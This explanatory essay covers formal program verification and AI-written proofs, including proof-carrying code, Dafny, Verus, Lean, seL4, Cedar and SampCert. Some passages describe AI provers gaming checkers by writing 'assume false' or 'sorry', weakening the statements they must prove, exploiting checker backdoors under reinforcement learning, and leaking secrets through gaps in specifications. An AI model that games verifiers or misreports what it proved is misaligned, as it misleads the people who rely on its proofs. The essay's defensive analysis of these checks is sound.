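# From AI theorem proving to AI-generated formally verified software

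## How a program is proved correct, and what AI adds

Formal verification means proving, in logic that a machine can check, that a computer program meets its specification, a precise description in a formal language of what the program must do. The proof holds for every input the specification covers, most of which nobody will ever try. The idea is nearly as old as the computer. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces it through papers by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. Until recently, people had to write almost all such proofs themselves, with some help from automatic tools.

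Language models that write machine-checked proofs in mathematics can now write them about programs too, partly because the same tool works for both. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a tool for writing proofs step by step, with software checking each step. The news list on the Lean project's website includes Anthropic's announcement of a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem and the launch of &Truth, a company with $70 million in seed funding for Lean-based software verification.

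In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2025) uses the word vericoding for a process in which a person writes a specification, an AI system writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification, and the person then runs a proof checker. He treats having the AI prove an existing program correct as a separate and easier task.

### Specification, implementation and proof

*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms, describes a verified program as a specification, an implementation and a proof. The specification consists of a precondition, which must be true before the program starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it ends. The implementation is the code that runs. The proof is whatever else the program's author has to write so that the checker can confirm that the code meets the specification, and none of it runs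 when the program does.

Linear search makes a good small example. The program walks through an array of numbers from the left, looking for a given number, the key. If it finds the key it returns the position, counting from 0. If it reaches the end without finding the key it returns −1. Write xs for the array, n for its length and r for the result. The postcondition then has two clauses:

- Found clause: if r ≥ 0, then r < n and xs[r] = key.
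- Not-found clause: if r < 0, then xs[j] ≠ key for every position j from 0 to n − 1.

The precondition is simply "true", because linear search works on any array. (Binary search, which is faster, would need the precondition that the array is sorted.)

The specification needs both clauses, because a program containing only the statement "return −1" would satisfy the found clause alone. The beginner's guide to Dafny, a language designed for verification, sets more or less this puzzle as an exercise. A later section covers specifications that are too weak in this way. Even with both clauses, the specification lets the program return either position if the key occurs twice.

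A specification can also be another program, one that is slow but obviously right. The Dafny guide defines the Fibonacci numbers by the usual recursive formula, which takes exponential time to run, and then proves that a fast loop computes the same values.

Proof can rule out errors that testing misses. A test checks a program on one input against one expected output. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) describes how a programmer tries particular cases, changes the program when a result is wrong, and after a reasonable variety of successes comes to believe that it will always work. Suppose a linear search mistakenly stops one element early. It passes every test in which the key is absent or in any position but the last, so a tester who never puts the key last will not see the bug.

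Verification requires a complete proof as well as working code. Zhao and colleagues count a submission as a failure if the program is right but part of the proof is missing.

### The claim as a Hoare triple

The usual way to write the claim "this program meets this specification" is a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. (Hoare himself put the braces around the program instead; later authors moved them.) Read aloud, it says: if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For the example:

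{ true } search { (r ≥ 0 ⇒ r < n ∧ xs[r] = key) ∧ (r < 0 ⇒ ∀j. 0 ≤ j < n ⇒ xs[j] ≠ key) }

This means that, for any array and key, if the program finishes, it returns either a position that holds the key or a negative number, and it returns a negative number only if the key is not in the array.

A triple requires Q to hold only if the program finishes, so a program that runs forever satisfies every triple. Logicians call this conditional claim partial correctness. Total correctness adds a proof that the program finishes.

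Hoare's paper gives a rule for each kind of statement, so that a proof about a whole program can follow the program's text. The rule for assignment works backwards. If Q is to be true after the program sets x to a value f, then Q with f written in place of x must be true before. For example, the last line of the search sets the result r to −1. When −1 replaces r in the postcondition, the found clause becomes "if −1 ≥ 0, then …", which is true because its premise is false. The not-found clause becomes "xs[j] ≠ key for every position j". So the proof must show that the key is absent from the entire array before this line runs, and only the loop can establish that.

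Loops are the hard part, because nobody knows in advance how many times a loop will run. The solution is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and still true after each pass. Hoare's rule says that if one pass of the body S preserves the invariant I whenever the loop condition B holds, then I survives the whole loop, and B is false at the end:

If {I ∧ B} S {I}, then {I} while B do S {I ∧ ¬B}.

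Let i be the position the search will examine next. The invariant is that 0 ≤ i ≤ n and that xs[j] ≠ key for every position j before i. In other words, the search has checked every element before position i and hasn't found the key. The Dafny notes from LEAP at Chapman list three conditions an invariant must meet, and this one meets them as follows.

- On entry, i = 0. There are no positions to the left of 0, so the claim about them is trivially true.
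- On each pass, the program compares xs[i] with the key. If they are equal it returns i, and the found clause holds, since the loop condition guarantees i < n. If they differ, the program adds 1 to i. The position it has just checked joins the ones behind it, and the invariant is true again.
- On exit, the loop condition i < n is false, so i ≥ n. The invariant says i ≤ n. Therefore i = n, and "every position to the left of i" now means every position in the array. That is exactly what the final line needs.

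Applying the same argument to the search that stops one element early reveals the bug without relying on test inputs. The loop can end with i = n − 1. The invariant then gives no information about the last element, so the exit step fails.

The loop terminates because the distance n − i shrinks on every pass and can't go below zero. This has to be proved separately from the invariants. The Dafny guide points out that a loop whose body does nothing also preserves its invariants.

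### The example in Dafny and Verus

Here is the search in Dafny, with the specification and the invariant in place.

```dafny
method Search(xs: array<int>, key: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= 0 ==> r < xs.Length && xs[r] == key
  ensures r < 0 ==> forall j :: 0 <= j < xs.Length ==> xs[j] != key
{
  var i := 0;
  while i < xs.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= xs.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> xs[j] != key
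  {
    if xs[i] == key { return i; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The `ensures` lines are the postcondition, and `==>` means "implies". A precondition would go on a `requires` line. The two `invariant` lines are the only part of the proof the programmer writes. Dafny infers that `xs.Length - i` is the shrinking quantity.

Dafny uses this text to generate verification conditions, which are logical formulas that together imply the Hoare triple. For `Search`, they are the entry, pass and exit steps above, along with the claims that every array access is in bounds and that the loop ends. Dafny gives the negation of each condition to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether any values of the variables make a formula about numbers, arrays and the like true. If no values make the negation true, the condition always holds. Tools that work this way, with the author writing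 annotations and the solver doing the proof, are called auto-active verifiers.

An error message from such a tool can mean either that the program violates its specification or that the solver failed to find a proof. Zhao and colleagues note that the general problem is undecidable, so on some formulas the solver runs forever or returns "unknown". To help the solver, the programmer adds hints, typically assertions, which are intermediate facts that the solver can prove first and then use.

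Dafny also checks each method separately. When another method calls `Search`, the verifier uses only the contract of `Search` and ignores its code. The code above returns the leftmost occurrence of the key, but the verifier can't use that fact when checking a caller, because the contract doesn't include it. This keeps checking fast, but the contract must include every property that callers rely on.

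Verus applies the same method to Rust, a language for systems software. The invariants look much the same, but the program is less like the mathematics used in its proof. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, and Dafny manages memory automatically. Verus programmers work with Rust's fixed-width integers and its ownership rules, which govern which part of a program may use a piece of memory. Zhao and colleagues print a sorted-array variant of linear search in both languages. At one point the Dafny version needs a single assertion, while the Verus version needs a block of proof code that first converts machine integers into mathematical ones.

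That extra labour matters because computer arithmetic differs from school arithmetic, as Hoare had already pointed out. He noted that a machine adding 1 to its largest number might stop, stay at the maximum, or wrap round to zero, and warned that a proof applies only to machines that behave as the proof assumes.

### The example in Lean

In Lean, the author typically writes the search as a recursive function and then states and proves theorems about it. The version below uses a list and returns `none` where the Dafny version returns −1.

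```lean
def search (key : Int) : List Int → Option Nat
  | [] => none
  | x :: xs => if x = key then some 0 else (search key xs).map (· + 1)

theorem search_none (key : Int) (xs : List Int)
    (h : search key xs = none) : ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≠ key := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => simp
  | cons x xs ih =>
    by_cases hx : x = key
    · simp [search, hx] at h
    · simp [search, hx] at h
      intro y hy
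      cases hy with
      | head => exact hx
      | tail _ hmem => exact ih h y hmem
```

The theorem is the not-found clause: if the search returns `none`, every element of the list differs from the key. The found clause would need its own theorem. Everything after `by` is the proof, which is by induction on the list. An empty list has no elements to check. For a list that starts with x, if x is the key, the search would have returned a position, which contradicts hypothesis `h`. If x is not the key, the induction hypothesis `ih` covers the rest of the list. The induction hypothesis serves the same purpose as the loop invariant did in Dafny.

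Commands such as `simp` and `cases` are tactics. In his talk *Lean*, Leo de Moura (2026), the tool's chief architect, compares proving to a game in which the board shows the goals and the known facts, and each tactic is a move that transforms the goal until nothing remains. The tactics produce a complete proof in a very basic language, and a small program called the kernel checks it. On one slide, de Moura defines an odd number as 2k + 1 and gives k = 2 as evidence that 3 is odd. The kernel rejects this proof because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5, but accepts it with k = 1.

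A tactic can therefore be arbitrarily complicated or buggy. *Trust*, a chapter of a guide to Lean's type checking, says that tactics need no trust because they only produce something for the kernel to check.

Lean differs less from Dafny than it used to. Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* describes a method that a Dafny user would recognise. The programmer writes an ordinary loop and supplies an invariant, a tactic called `mvcgen` breaks the claim into verification conditions, and another tactic, `grind`, tries to prove them. One example is a loop that looks for duplicates in a list and, like the search, returns early if it finds one. Its invariant therefore has one part for when the loop continues and another for when it has stopped early. `grind` still has to produce an ordinary Lean proof for the kernel to check.

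### How an AI prover works

An AI prover proposes a proof, receives the checker's error messages, revises the proof and tries again. The Dafny guide takes its reader through such a sequence for linear search, and a model could follow the same steps. The first attempt has the right code but no invariants, and Dafny reports that it can't prove one of the postconditions. The second adds the invariant that the key is nowhere to the left of index i. Dafny then reports a possible out-of-range access in that invariant, because it can't yet prove that i stays within the array. The third attempt adds the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n, and Dafny accepts the proof.

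Zhao and colleagues publish the prompts that drive their version of the loop. The opening prompt gives the model an English description of the algorithm and a file with the formal specification already filled in, and tells it not to change that specification. After each failure, the model gets the error messages and is told to return the whole file again. Most of the models in the study had 15 rounds. The experiments also compare a few long chains of repairs with many independent attempts that use the same amount of computing.

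The prompts also forbid a list of shortcuts. Dafny's `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, and Lean's `sorry` placeholder stands in for a missing proof. Both are useful while work is in progress. But anything follows from a false assumption, so a model can "prove" any claim by writing `assume false`, and whoever runs the loop has to check for this.

The loop makes sense because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Tegmark compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise, and says a proof checker takes 300 lines of Python. An unreliable prover is therefore tolerable, since its wrong attempts use computing time but the checker rejects them.

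Developers can also use the checker's verdicts to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. A proof checker can supply the reward, giving 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else, however convincing it sounds. Training this way needs no human grader or reference proof, so the system can practise on statements that no person has yet proved.

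The historical example is AlphaProof, a reinforcement-learning system for formal mathematics. Google DeepMind says on Lean's website that it built AlphaProof with Lean. The system contributed to a silver-medal result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and de Moura lists it first among systems that have solved Olympiad problems with formal proofs.

The method also applies to programs. Zhao and colleagues cite Re:Form, a 2025 project that used reinforcement learning, with feedback from the verifier, to train a system to write Dafny code. But a system trained to pass a checker learns to pass it by any means that works. De Moura quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that proof assistants must have no backdoors, because reinforcement learning is so good at finding them.

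### The trusted base

Everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean is called the trusted base. For a verified program that somebody actually runs, it contains:

- the specification, which has to say what its author intended;
- the logic of the tool, along with any axioms or assumptions that the proof uses;
- the checker, which must not accept a false proof;
- the compiler, which must turn the program into machine code with the same behaviour;
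- the hardware and the operating system, which must behave as the proof assumes.

The AI system that wrote the program and the proof does not have to be trusted, unless it also helped make something that does. The compiler has to be trusted only if the program will be run. *Trust* explains that in Lean, a theorem about a program depends on the kernel, while the behaviour of the compiled program also depends on the Lean compiler, which translates the program into C, and on the C compiler.

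The tools differ mainly in what they require of the author and in how large the checker is.

| Tool | What the author adds to program and specification | What the checker consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Loop invariants; assertions and lemmas where the solver needs help | The translation into verification conditions, and the SMT solver |
| Verus | The same, plus conversions between machine integers and mathematical ones | The translation into verification conditions, and the SMT solver |
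| Lean | A proof of each theorem, by tactics or with an invariant and automation | The kernel |

Zhao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between trust and automation. An SMT solver is a very large program with a history of bugs, while Lean's kernel is small. A later section describes flaws found in both kinds of checker.

How much checking a Lean proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean reference manual distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who may try to deceive the system, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For an honest author's everyday work, the check marks in the editor are enough, but they don't show whether an earlier result that the theorem depends on contains a `sorry`. The manual therefore also recommends a command that lists every axiom the theorem depends on. The strictest procedure uses a tool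 called comparator. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, replays it outside the sandbox with Lean's kernel, with an independently written checker, or with both, and confirms that the proved theorem matches the one in the trusted file.

The manual still lists assumptions, such as a sound logic, a secure sandbox and no bug common to every checker used. Another is that the statement in the trusted file is the right one. If someone leaves the not-found clause out of the specification for linear search, comparator will accept a proof about a program that always returns −1. De Moura expects AI systems to write the proofs and code, and even draft the specifications, but he leaves a person to read the formal statement and decide whether it is what they meant.

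## Proof-carrying code: accepting a program from an author you do not trust

You can check a proof without knowing who wrote it. Necula and Lee, two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, based a security scheme on this fact in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). They wanted an operating system to be able to safely run a stranger's program inside its own memory, where one bad write could crash the machine. In their scheme, called proof-carrying code, the stranger delivers the program with a proof that it is safe, and the operating system checks the proof before running the program. The current argument for accepting AI-written programs is largely the same, with a language model in place of the stranger.

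### The protocol

The scheme has a producer, who writes the program, and a recipient, who runs it.

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It contains a precondition, which the recipient promises to meet, a set of axioms and rules for proofs, and a generator that turns any program into a logical formula.
2. The producer runs the generator on the finished machine code. If the resulting formula has a proof, the program can never break the policy.
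3. The producer finds a proof, by whatever means, and packs it with the code.
4. The recipient runs the generator again on the code that arrived, and checks that the enclosed proof really proves the resulting formula. From then on the program can run any number of times without further checks.

Necula and Lee work through a small example. An operating system keeps a table with an entry for each user. An entry has a tag and, 8 bytes further on, a data word. The user's program may read both, but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The operating system starts the program with the address of the entry in register r0. The program adds 1 to the data word if the tag allows it. With m[a] for the contents of memory at address a, and a little simplification, the formula is:

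∀r0 ∀m. Pre ⇒ read(r0) ∧ read(r0 + 8) ∧ (m[r0] ≠ 0 ⇒ write(r0 + 8))

The generator works backwards from the last instruction, as in Hoare's assignment rule, and adds a condition for every memory access. Here each condition follows from the precondition, so the proof is short, and the checker took 1.4 milliseconds to accept it. If the producer forgets to test the tag, the last part of the formula becomes write(r0 + 8), no longer conditional on the tag. The precondition doesn't imply that, so the producer has no valid proof to send.

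The recipient computes the formula from the code that arrived, so tampering achieves little. Altered code will nearly always have a different formula, and the old proof won't be valid for it. If an attacker changes both the code and the proof, and the proof is valid for the new formula, the altered program is safe too.

Necula's 1997 follow-up paper, *Proof-Carrying Code*, compares a safety proof with a digital signature, which shows only who produced a program. People we trust make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. This is true, but a signature also lets a recipient detect that an attacker has replaced one safe program with another, which checking the proof alone would not reveal.

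### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tried the scheme on packet filters, small programs that look at each packet arriving from the network and decide whether an application should receive it. Filters run constantly, so running them inside the operating system saves time. The policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards. The last rule prevents loops, so the filter always finishes.

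They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and measured them on a 175-MHz workstation:

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together (bytes) | Time to check the proof (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| Packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| Packets for one TCP port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

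The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds with a theorem prover that Necula and Lee call a toy, which was thousands of times as long as checking one. The checker was about five pages of C.

The proof-carrying filters ran about ten times faster than the usual filters of the time, which ran in an interpreter that checked every memory access. They were also about 25% faster than filters that used software fault isolation, a technique that inserts run-time checks into the machine code. For the fourth filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets when compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 when compared with fault isolation. On the network used for the measurements, 28,000 packets arrived in about half a minute.

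This is good evidence that checking can be fast, though the programs were tiny and had no loops. Necula and Lee also tried one program with a loop, a 39-instruction checksum routine. Its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but they had to write the loop invariants by hand, which they named as the main obstacle to automating the method. They also warned that proofs can in principle grow exponentially with the size of the program.

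### Foundational proof-carrying code

The recipient in this scheme trusts the formula generator and the axioms as well as the checker. A mistake in the generator would cause the author to prove and the recipient to check the wrong formula. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that one commercial system's generator was 23,000 lines of C. As for the axioms, Necula admits he chose his rules for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly" and added more as he needed them. Later systems added rules about data types, which their designers had proved correct on paper but not by machine.

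Appel's version removes the generator and the typing rules from the trusted base. The recipient keeps only general mathematical logic with a few axioms of arithmetic, a definition of what each machine instruction does, and the safety policy. Write s → s′ if executing one instruction takes the machine from state s to state s′. Appel defines this relation so that a forbidden action, such as reading an address outside the permitted range, leads nowhere. A state is then safe if the machine can never get stuck:

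safe(s) ≡ ∀s′. (s →* s′) ⇒ ∃s″. s′ → s″

Here →* means any number of steps, including none. A program is safe if starting it always gives a safe state, wherever it is in memory. The producer has to prove directly that the program is safe. Any typing rule or shortcut for reasoning about programs becomes a lemma, which the producer proves and the recipient's checker verifies along with the rest of the proof.

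*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) reports a total trusted base of under 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 for an earlier proof-carrying system for Java and between 50,000 and 200,000 for ordinary Java virtual machines. About 1,865 of those lines state the theorem to be proved, mostly by describing the Sparc processor. They matter as much as the checker because, as the paper puts it, "An accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem."

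The smaller trusted base made the proofs much harder. By 2001, Appel's group had written about thirty thousand lines of machine-checked proof, and had been unable to handle mutable data structures for over a year. That much work is very hard to justify for a human producer, but seems easier to justify if a machine writes the proofs.

### The argument for AI authors

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make proof-carrying code central to a plan for controlling advanced AI. They extend it from memory safety to any property that people can write down formally, and they want computer hardware that refuses to run programs without valid proofs. They think an AI system could supply the proofs because people can check them whether or not the system is aligned, meaning that its goals match what people want. A later section covers their claims about AI risk.

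Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. A small program can check a proof cheaply and reliably.
2. A valid proof shows that the program meets its specification, however dishonest or incompetent the author.
3. AI systems make such proofs cheap to produce.
4. Therefore people can accept AI-written programs without reading them.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that, for most software, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of proving them absent, so developers sensibly don't bother. His example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose proof took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or about half a person-day per line. If AI makes proofs vastly cheaper, they could cost less than the bugs. AI also makes proofs more useful because it produces a lot of code that people would otherwise have to review. Kleppmann therefore expects formal verification to go mainstream "in the foreseeable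 future". He doesn't define mainstream or give a date, so it will be hard to tell when the prediction has failed.

The premise that checking is fast and reliable is plausible for tools that produce a proof, such as Lean. Kleppmann's description of the checker as a small, verified program doesn't fit Dafny or Verus, neither of which gives the recipient a proof in the 1996 sense. The SMT solver just reports that a formula has no solution, so a recipient who doubts the result can only run a large solver again.

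In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) tries to fix this. AI agents in his project extended z3, the solver Verus uses, to write a certificate for each such answer, and built verified programs to check the certificates. All 3,726 solver queries from 20 Rust packages passed. The packages were the project's own examples and checkers, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on other people's software. The recipient must also still trust the part of Verus that reads the Rust program. But the method brings SMT-based verification much closer to the original protocol, with an untrusted solver as the producer.

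A valid proof establishes the same thing whether or not the program's author is honest, but the author's honesty matters a great deal wherever the specification leaves a choice open. The specification of linear search in the previous section allows either position as the answer when the key occurs twice. An honest programmer would return the leftmost without thinking about it. A malicious one could choose between the two positions to leak one bit of secret data per call, and the program could still be proved to meet the specification.

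A dishonest or over-eager author will also look for ways to bypass the checker. Philipp tested his safeguards by planting defects. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the ordinary tools around them, which enforce rules such as not editing the specification, had six gaps, which he then fixed.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a blog post by one of the developers of a verified compiler, reports that an AI agent wrote a 7,800-line proof in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand. Later sections examine how typical this is. The post also warns that models sometimes quietly weaken the statement they are supposed to prove. Under the 1996 protocol, the program's author can't do this, because the recipient holds the policy and computes the formula to be proved. Anyone who lets a model edit the specification and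 the proof in the same file loses this protection, which Lean's comparator restores.

People can skip reading the code and the proof, but they still have to read the specification, including every definition it depends on. *P³* (2026), which describes a system for generating verified Lean programs, holds users who write their own specifications fully responsible for making them adequate. Kleppmann also accepts this, and replies that writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof. That is surely right for seL4. But verification will always take some work, and Kleppmann notes that users, not developers, bear most of the cost of bugs, so a developer might decide that even a modest specification isn't worth the trouble.

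### Does Rice's theorem rule this out?

There is a well-known reason to think that the whole project is impossible. Rice's theorem says that, for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. ("Non-trivial" just means that some programs have the property and others don't.)

The same kind of argument applies to memory safety. For any program P, we can build a second program that simulates P harmlessly and then writes to a forbidden address if P finishes. The second program is safe exactly when P runs forever. An algorithm that could decide safety for every program could therefore decide which programs run forever, and Turing showed that no algorithm can do that.

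But proof-carrying code doesn't need such an algorithm. The recipient only has to check the proof of safety that comes with the program, and an algorithm can do that line by line. If the proof is missing or wrong, the recipient rejects the program, even though it may be safe.

The burden of finding a proof falls on the producer, who can also choose how to write the program, a freedom the theorem doesn't take into account. If the producer can't prove one version safe, another may be easier to prove. Necula and Lee point out that the producer can also insert extra run-time checks. For example, if nobody can prove that an index i stays inside an array of length n, the producer can add a line that stops the program unless 0 ≤ i < n. The access after that line is then trivially safe, though the program runs a little slower and might stop when it shouldn't. A step counter makes termination provable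 in the same way.

For any sound set of rules, some safe programs have no proof of safety. If every safe program had one, we could decide safety by running two searches in parallel, one listing all possible proofs until one fits the program, and the other running the program on all possible inputs until it breaks the policy. One of the two would have to succeed, which contradicts the result above. This limit matters only to a producer who needs one of those particular programs and can't use a substitute.

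Run-time checks work less well for richer specifications. A program can check that its output is sorted before returning it, but checking that an array search was right to return "not found" means searching the array again. And sometimes the producer can't choose the program, because it already exists.

Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are too messy inside to verify easily, and expect that AI will instead write conventional programs that people can deploy with proofs. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes a more pessimistic view, that proving anything non-trivial about an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. This is an intuition about complexity, not a consequence of Rice's theorem. It may well be correct for a whole advanced AI system, but it is no reason to doubt a proof about a packet filter, or about an ordinary program designed with the proof in mind.

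### What a memory-safety proof leaves out

The postcondition in the packet-filter policy was "true", so Necula and Lee required nothing of the filter's answer. A filter that rejects every packet satisfies the policy, as does one that watches the wrong port. In Necula's 1997 example, an assembly routine adds up the numbers in a list, and the policy requires the result to be an integer, so a routine that always returns 0 would pass.

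This was deliberate, because the people running the operating system only needed to know that a filter couldn't damage anything else. If a filter gave wrong answers, the user who had installed it would suffer and could fix it. One policy, written once by an expert, therefore worked for every filter anyone might submit.

The recipient of AI-written software is usually the person who wanted the program, and wants it to do a particular job. A general policy such as memory safety is still worth having, but a program can satisfy it and still pay the wrong amounts on a payroll. Ruling that out requires somebody to write a new specification for each program. I think this is the biggest difference between the scheme that Necula and Lee tested and the one that people now propose, and the 1996 experiment provides no evidence about how hard such specifications are to write.

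### Why few people adopted it, and what AI changes

Proof-carrying code remained mostly a research subject, partly because proofs were hard to produce. Necula thought in 1997 that proving programs one by one was unlikely to scale to realistic sizes. He had more hope for compilers that would produce a proof while translating the program, as the earlier Java system in Appel's comparison did. But such a compiler can only carry over properties that the source language already guarantees, such as type safety. It cannot prove that the program does what it was written to do.

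AI can plausibly remove this obstacle. A language model can propose loop invariants, which Necula and Lee had to write by hand, and can attempt a proof of any specification, not just type safety. The change is far from complete. Danial (2026), in *TrustedCode*, says that few people use language models for formal verification in practice because it is still difficult to write specifications and verify programs against them.

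Better provers don't bring about agreement on a common logic or a hardware standard. Necula pointed out that if proof-carrying programs were to circulate widely, all recipients would have to adopt the same rules of proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan also needs a global industry standard for hardware.

Proof-carrying code also had rivals that required less work. Necula and Lee conceded that signatures would probably be faster to check than proofs and much faster to generate. Linux's eBPF, the successor to the interpreted packet filters in their experiment, takes programs without proofs and analyses them with a verifier inside the operating system. Flaws in that verifier have let malicious programs reach protected memory, and most Linux distributions now allow only privileged users to load eBPF programs. A small proof checker would have been useful here, but *Safe and usable kernel extensions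 with Rax* (2025) describes another solution. Developers write extensions in the safe part of Rust, where the compiler enforces memory safety and a small run-time system handles matters such as termination, so the extensions need no separate verification.

An AI system can also write safe Rust, so if the recipient wants only memory safety, proofs that are easy to produce may change little. They are most useful for properties that no compiler or run-time check can guarantee, and those are the properties that somebody has to specify.

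## Verified software in industrial use

The operating-system kernel seL4, Kleppmann's example, is the usual baseline for claims that AI has greatly reduced the work of verification. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, the proof covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C and is 200,000 lines long. The proof took 20 person-years, which some press reports have misstated as 20 years. About nine of those person-years went into reusable tools and libraries, and the team expected a second kernel of the same kind to take only six. An AI system that verifies a similar kernel today should therefore be compared with six person-years rather than 20.

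Extending a verified system also takes work. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report spending another 40.7 person-months proving that seL4 stops information from leaking between programs it is meant to keep apart. Only half of that time went to the new proof, and most of the rest went to changing the specification and repairing the earlier proofs. The theorem doesn't cover timing, so secrets might still leak through how long an operation takes.

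CompCert, a verified compiler for C, took less work. In 2009 Leroy, who led the project, reported that it consisted of 42,000 lines of Rocq and had taken about 3 person-years.

Both were research projects. Amazon and Microsoft have since verified parts of their own products, and they differ most in how they connect the proof to the code that customers run.

### Cedar: a proved model and a tested program

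Cedar is a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, for writing rules about who may do what in an application. One rule might permit the owner of a to-do list to do anything with it, and another might forbid interns to create lists. When someone requests an action, the application sends the request to Cedar's authorizer, which allows it if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. Two AWS services use Cedar, according to the abstract of a talk called *Cedar*.

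*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of Cedar's core: a short, readable model in Lean and the Rust code that customers run. The Rust version is about ten times as long because it has optimizations, helpful error messages and a parser. The team has proved properties only of the Lean model, not of the Rust code.

The theorems about the model include these:

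- If any forbid rule applies, the authorizer denies the request.
- If no permit rule applies, the authorizer denies the request.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- If the validator, a tool that checks rules against a description of the application's data, accepts a rule, then evaluating that rule never causes a type error.
- Every function terminates.

The theorem about the validator was by far the hardest, and accounts for most of the proof.

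The team uses differential random testing to check the Rust code against the model. A program generates millions of random inputs, runs both versions on each, and reports any difference. A purely random rule will usually refer to data that doesn't exist, and so will test only the error handling. The generator therefore creates a description of an application first, then data that fits it, and then rules and requests about that data. Each test runs for six hours a day.

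The team found four bugs while writing the proofs, including one that made the validator run forever on a certain input. Testing found 21 more, 10 by comparing the two versions and 11 by testing the Rust alone. In one case the error was in the Lean model, which rejected a valid way of writing an internet address.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the testing missed. One was the validator bug that the proofs exposed. Another was in the Rust code for the `in` operator, which decides, for example, whether a user belongs to a group, so a mistake there could give the wrong people access. The random inputs never triggered this bug, but a proof about the Rust code would have had to account for it.

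The team didn't try to prove the Rust code correct because they thought that the available tools, including Verus and Aeneas, couldn't yet handle enough of the language. They also considered running the Lean version in production. It would have been fast enough, since its authorizer took a median of 6 microseconds in tests, compared with 10 for the Rust version. But few programmers know Lean, and the C code that its compiler generates is hard to debug.

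Disselkoen and colleagues don't mention AI. Others have since used AI to write Cedar rules, which is a different task from verifying Cedar. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts the rules and Cedar's analysis tools return errors and counterexamples. On 200 cases with a known correct answer, the system's rules were equivalent to that answer 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the rules directly.

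### SampCert: verified random noise

Suppose a researcher wants to publish how many people in a database have a certain genetic mutation, without revealing whether any particular person does. Differential privacy is a way of doing this by adding random noise to the count. A randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases t and t′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

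Pr[M(t) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(t′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, the result is nearly as likely with the person's record as without it, so it reveals very little about that person.

This works only if the noise has the right distribution. Ordinary programs draw it using floating-point numbers, which are rounded, and researchers have used the rounding errors to break the privacy guarantee. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) presents SampCert, a Lean library that avoids floating-point numbers. Its samplers turn random bytes into whole numbers by exact arithmetic.

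In Lean, each sampler is a function that gives the probability of every possible result. The main theorems establish that these probabilities match the formulas for the discrete Laplace and Gaussian distributions. This is difficult to prove because a sampler keeps drawing candidates until it accepts one, so its loop has no maximum length. The proof works out the probabilities for a loop cut off after n passes, then takes the limit as n grows.

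Proving that Gaussian noise protects privacy takes some real mathematics. One step is to show that, for any shift μ,

Σ e^(−(x−μ)²/2σ²) ≤ Σ e^(−x²/2σ²),

where both sums run over all the integers x. If these were integrals over the real line, the two sides would obviously be equal, because shifting a curve doesn't change the area under it. For sums the inequality is less obvious, and the standard proof uses Fourier analysis and a result called the Poisson summation formula. Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, already contained both, so the team could follow the proof on paper. De Moura (2025), in *Verified Collaboration*, says that SampCert "would not exist without Mathlib".

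SampCert is good evidence that formalized mathematics can help secure a commercial product. But the mathematics it relied on was a textbook result, so SampCert is much weaker evidence about the practical value of formalizing new research.

The proofs also made the code easier to optimize. The team wrote two Laplace samplers, one faster for narrow distributions and one for wide ones, and proved that they give the same probabilities. The program can then safely switch between them. The resulting Gaussian sampler is more than twice as fast as the Python code published by the designers of the algorithm. (A June 2026 presentation by the Lean team names a different library, diffprivlib, as the slower one. In the measurements by de Medeiros and colleagues, diffprivlib is actually faster when the noise is small, though it uses some floating-point arithmetic.)

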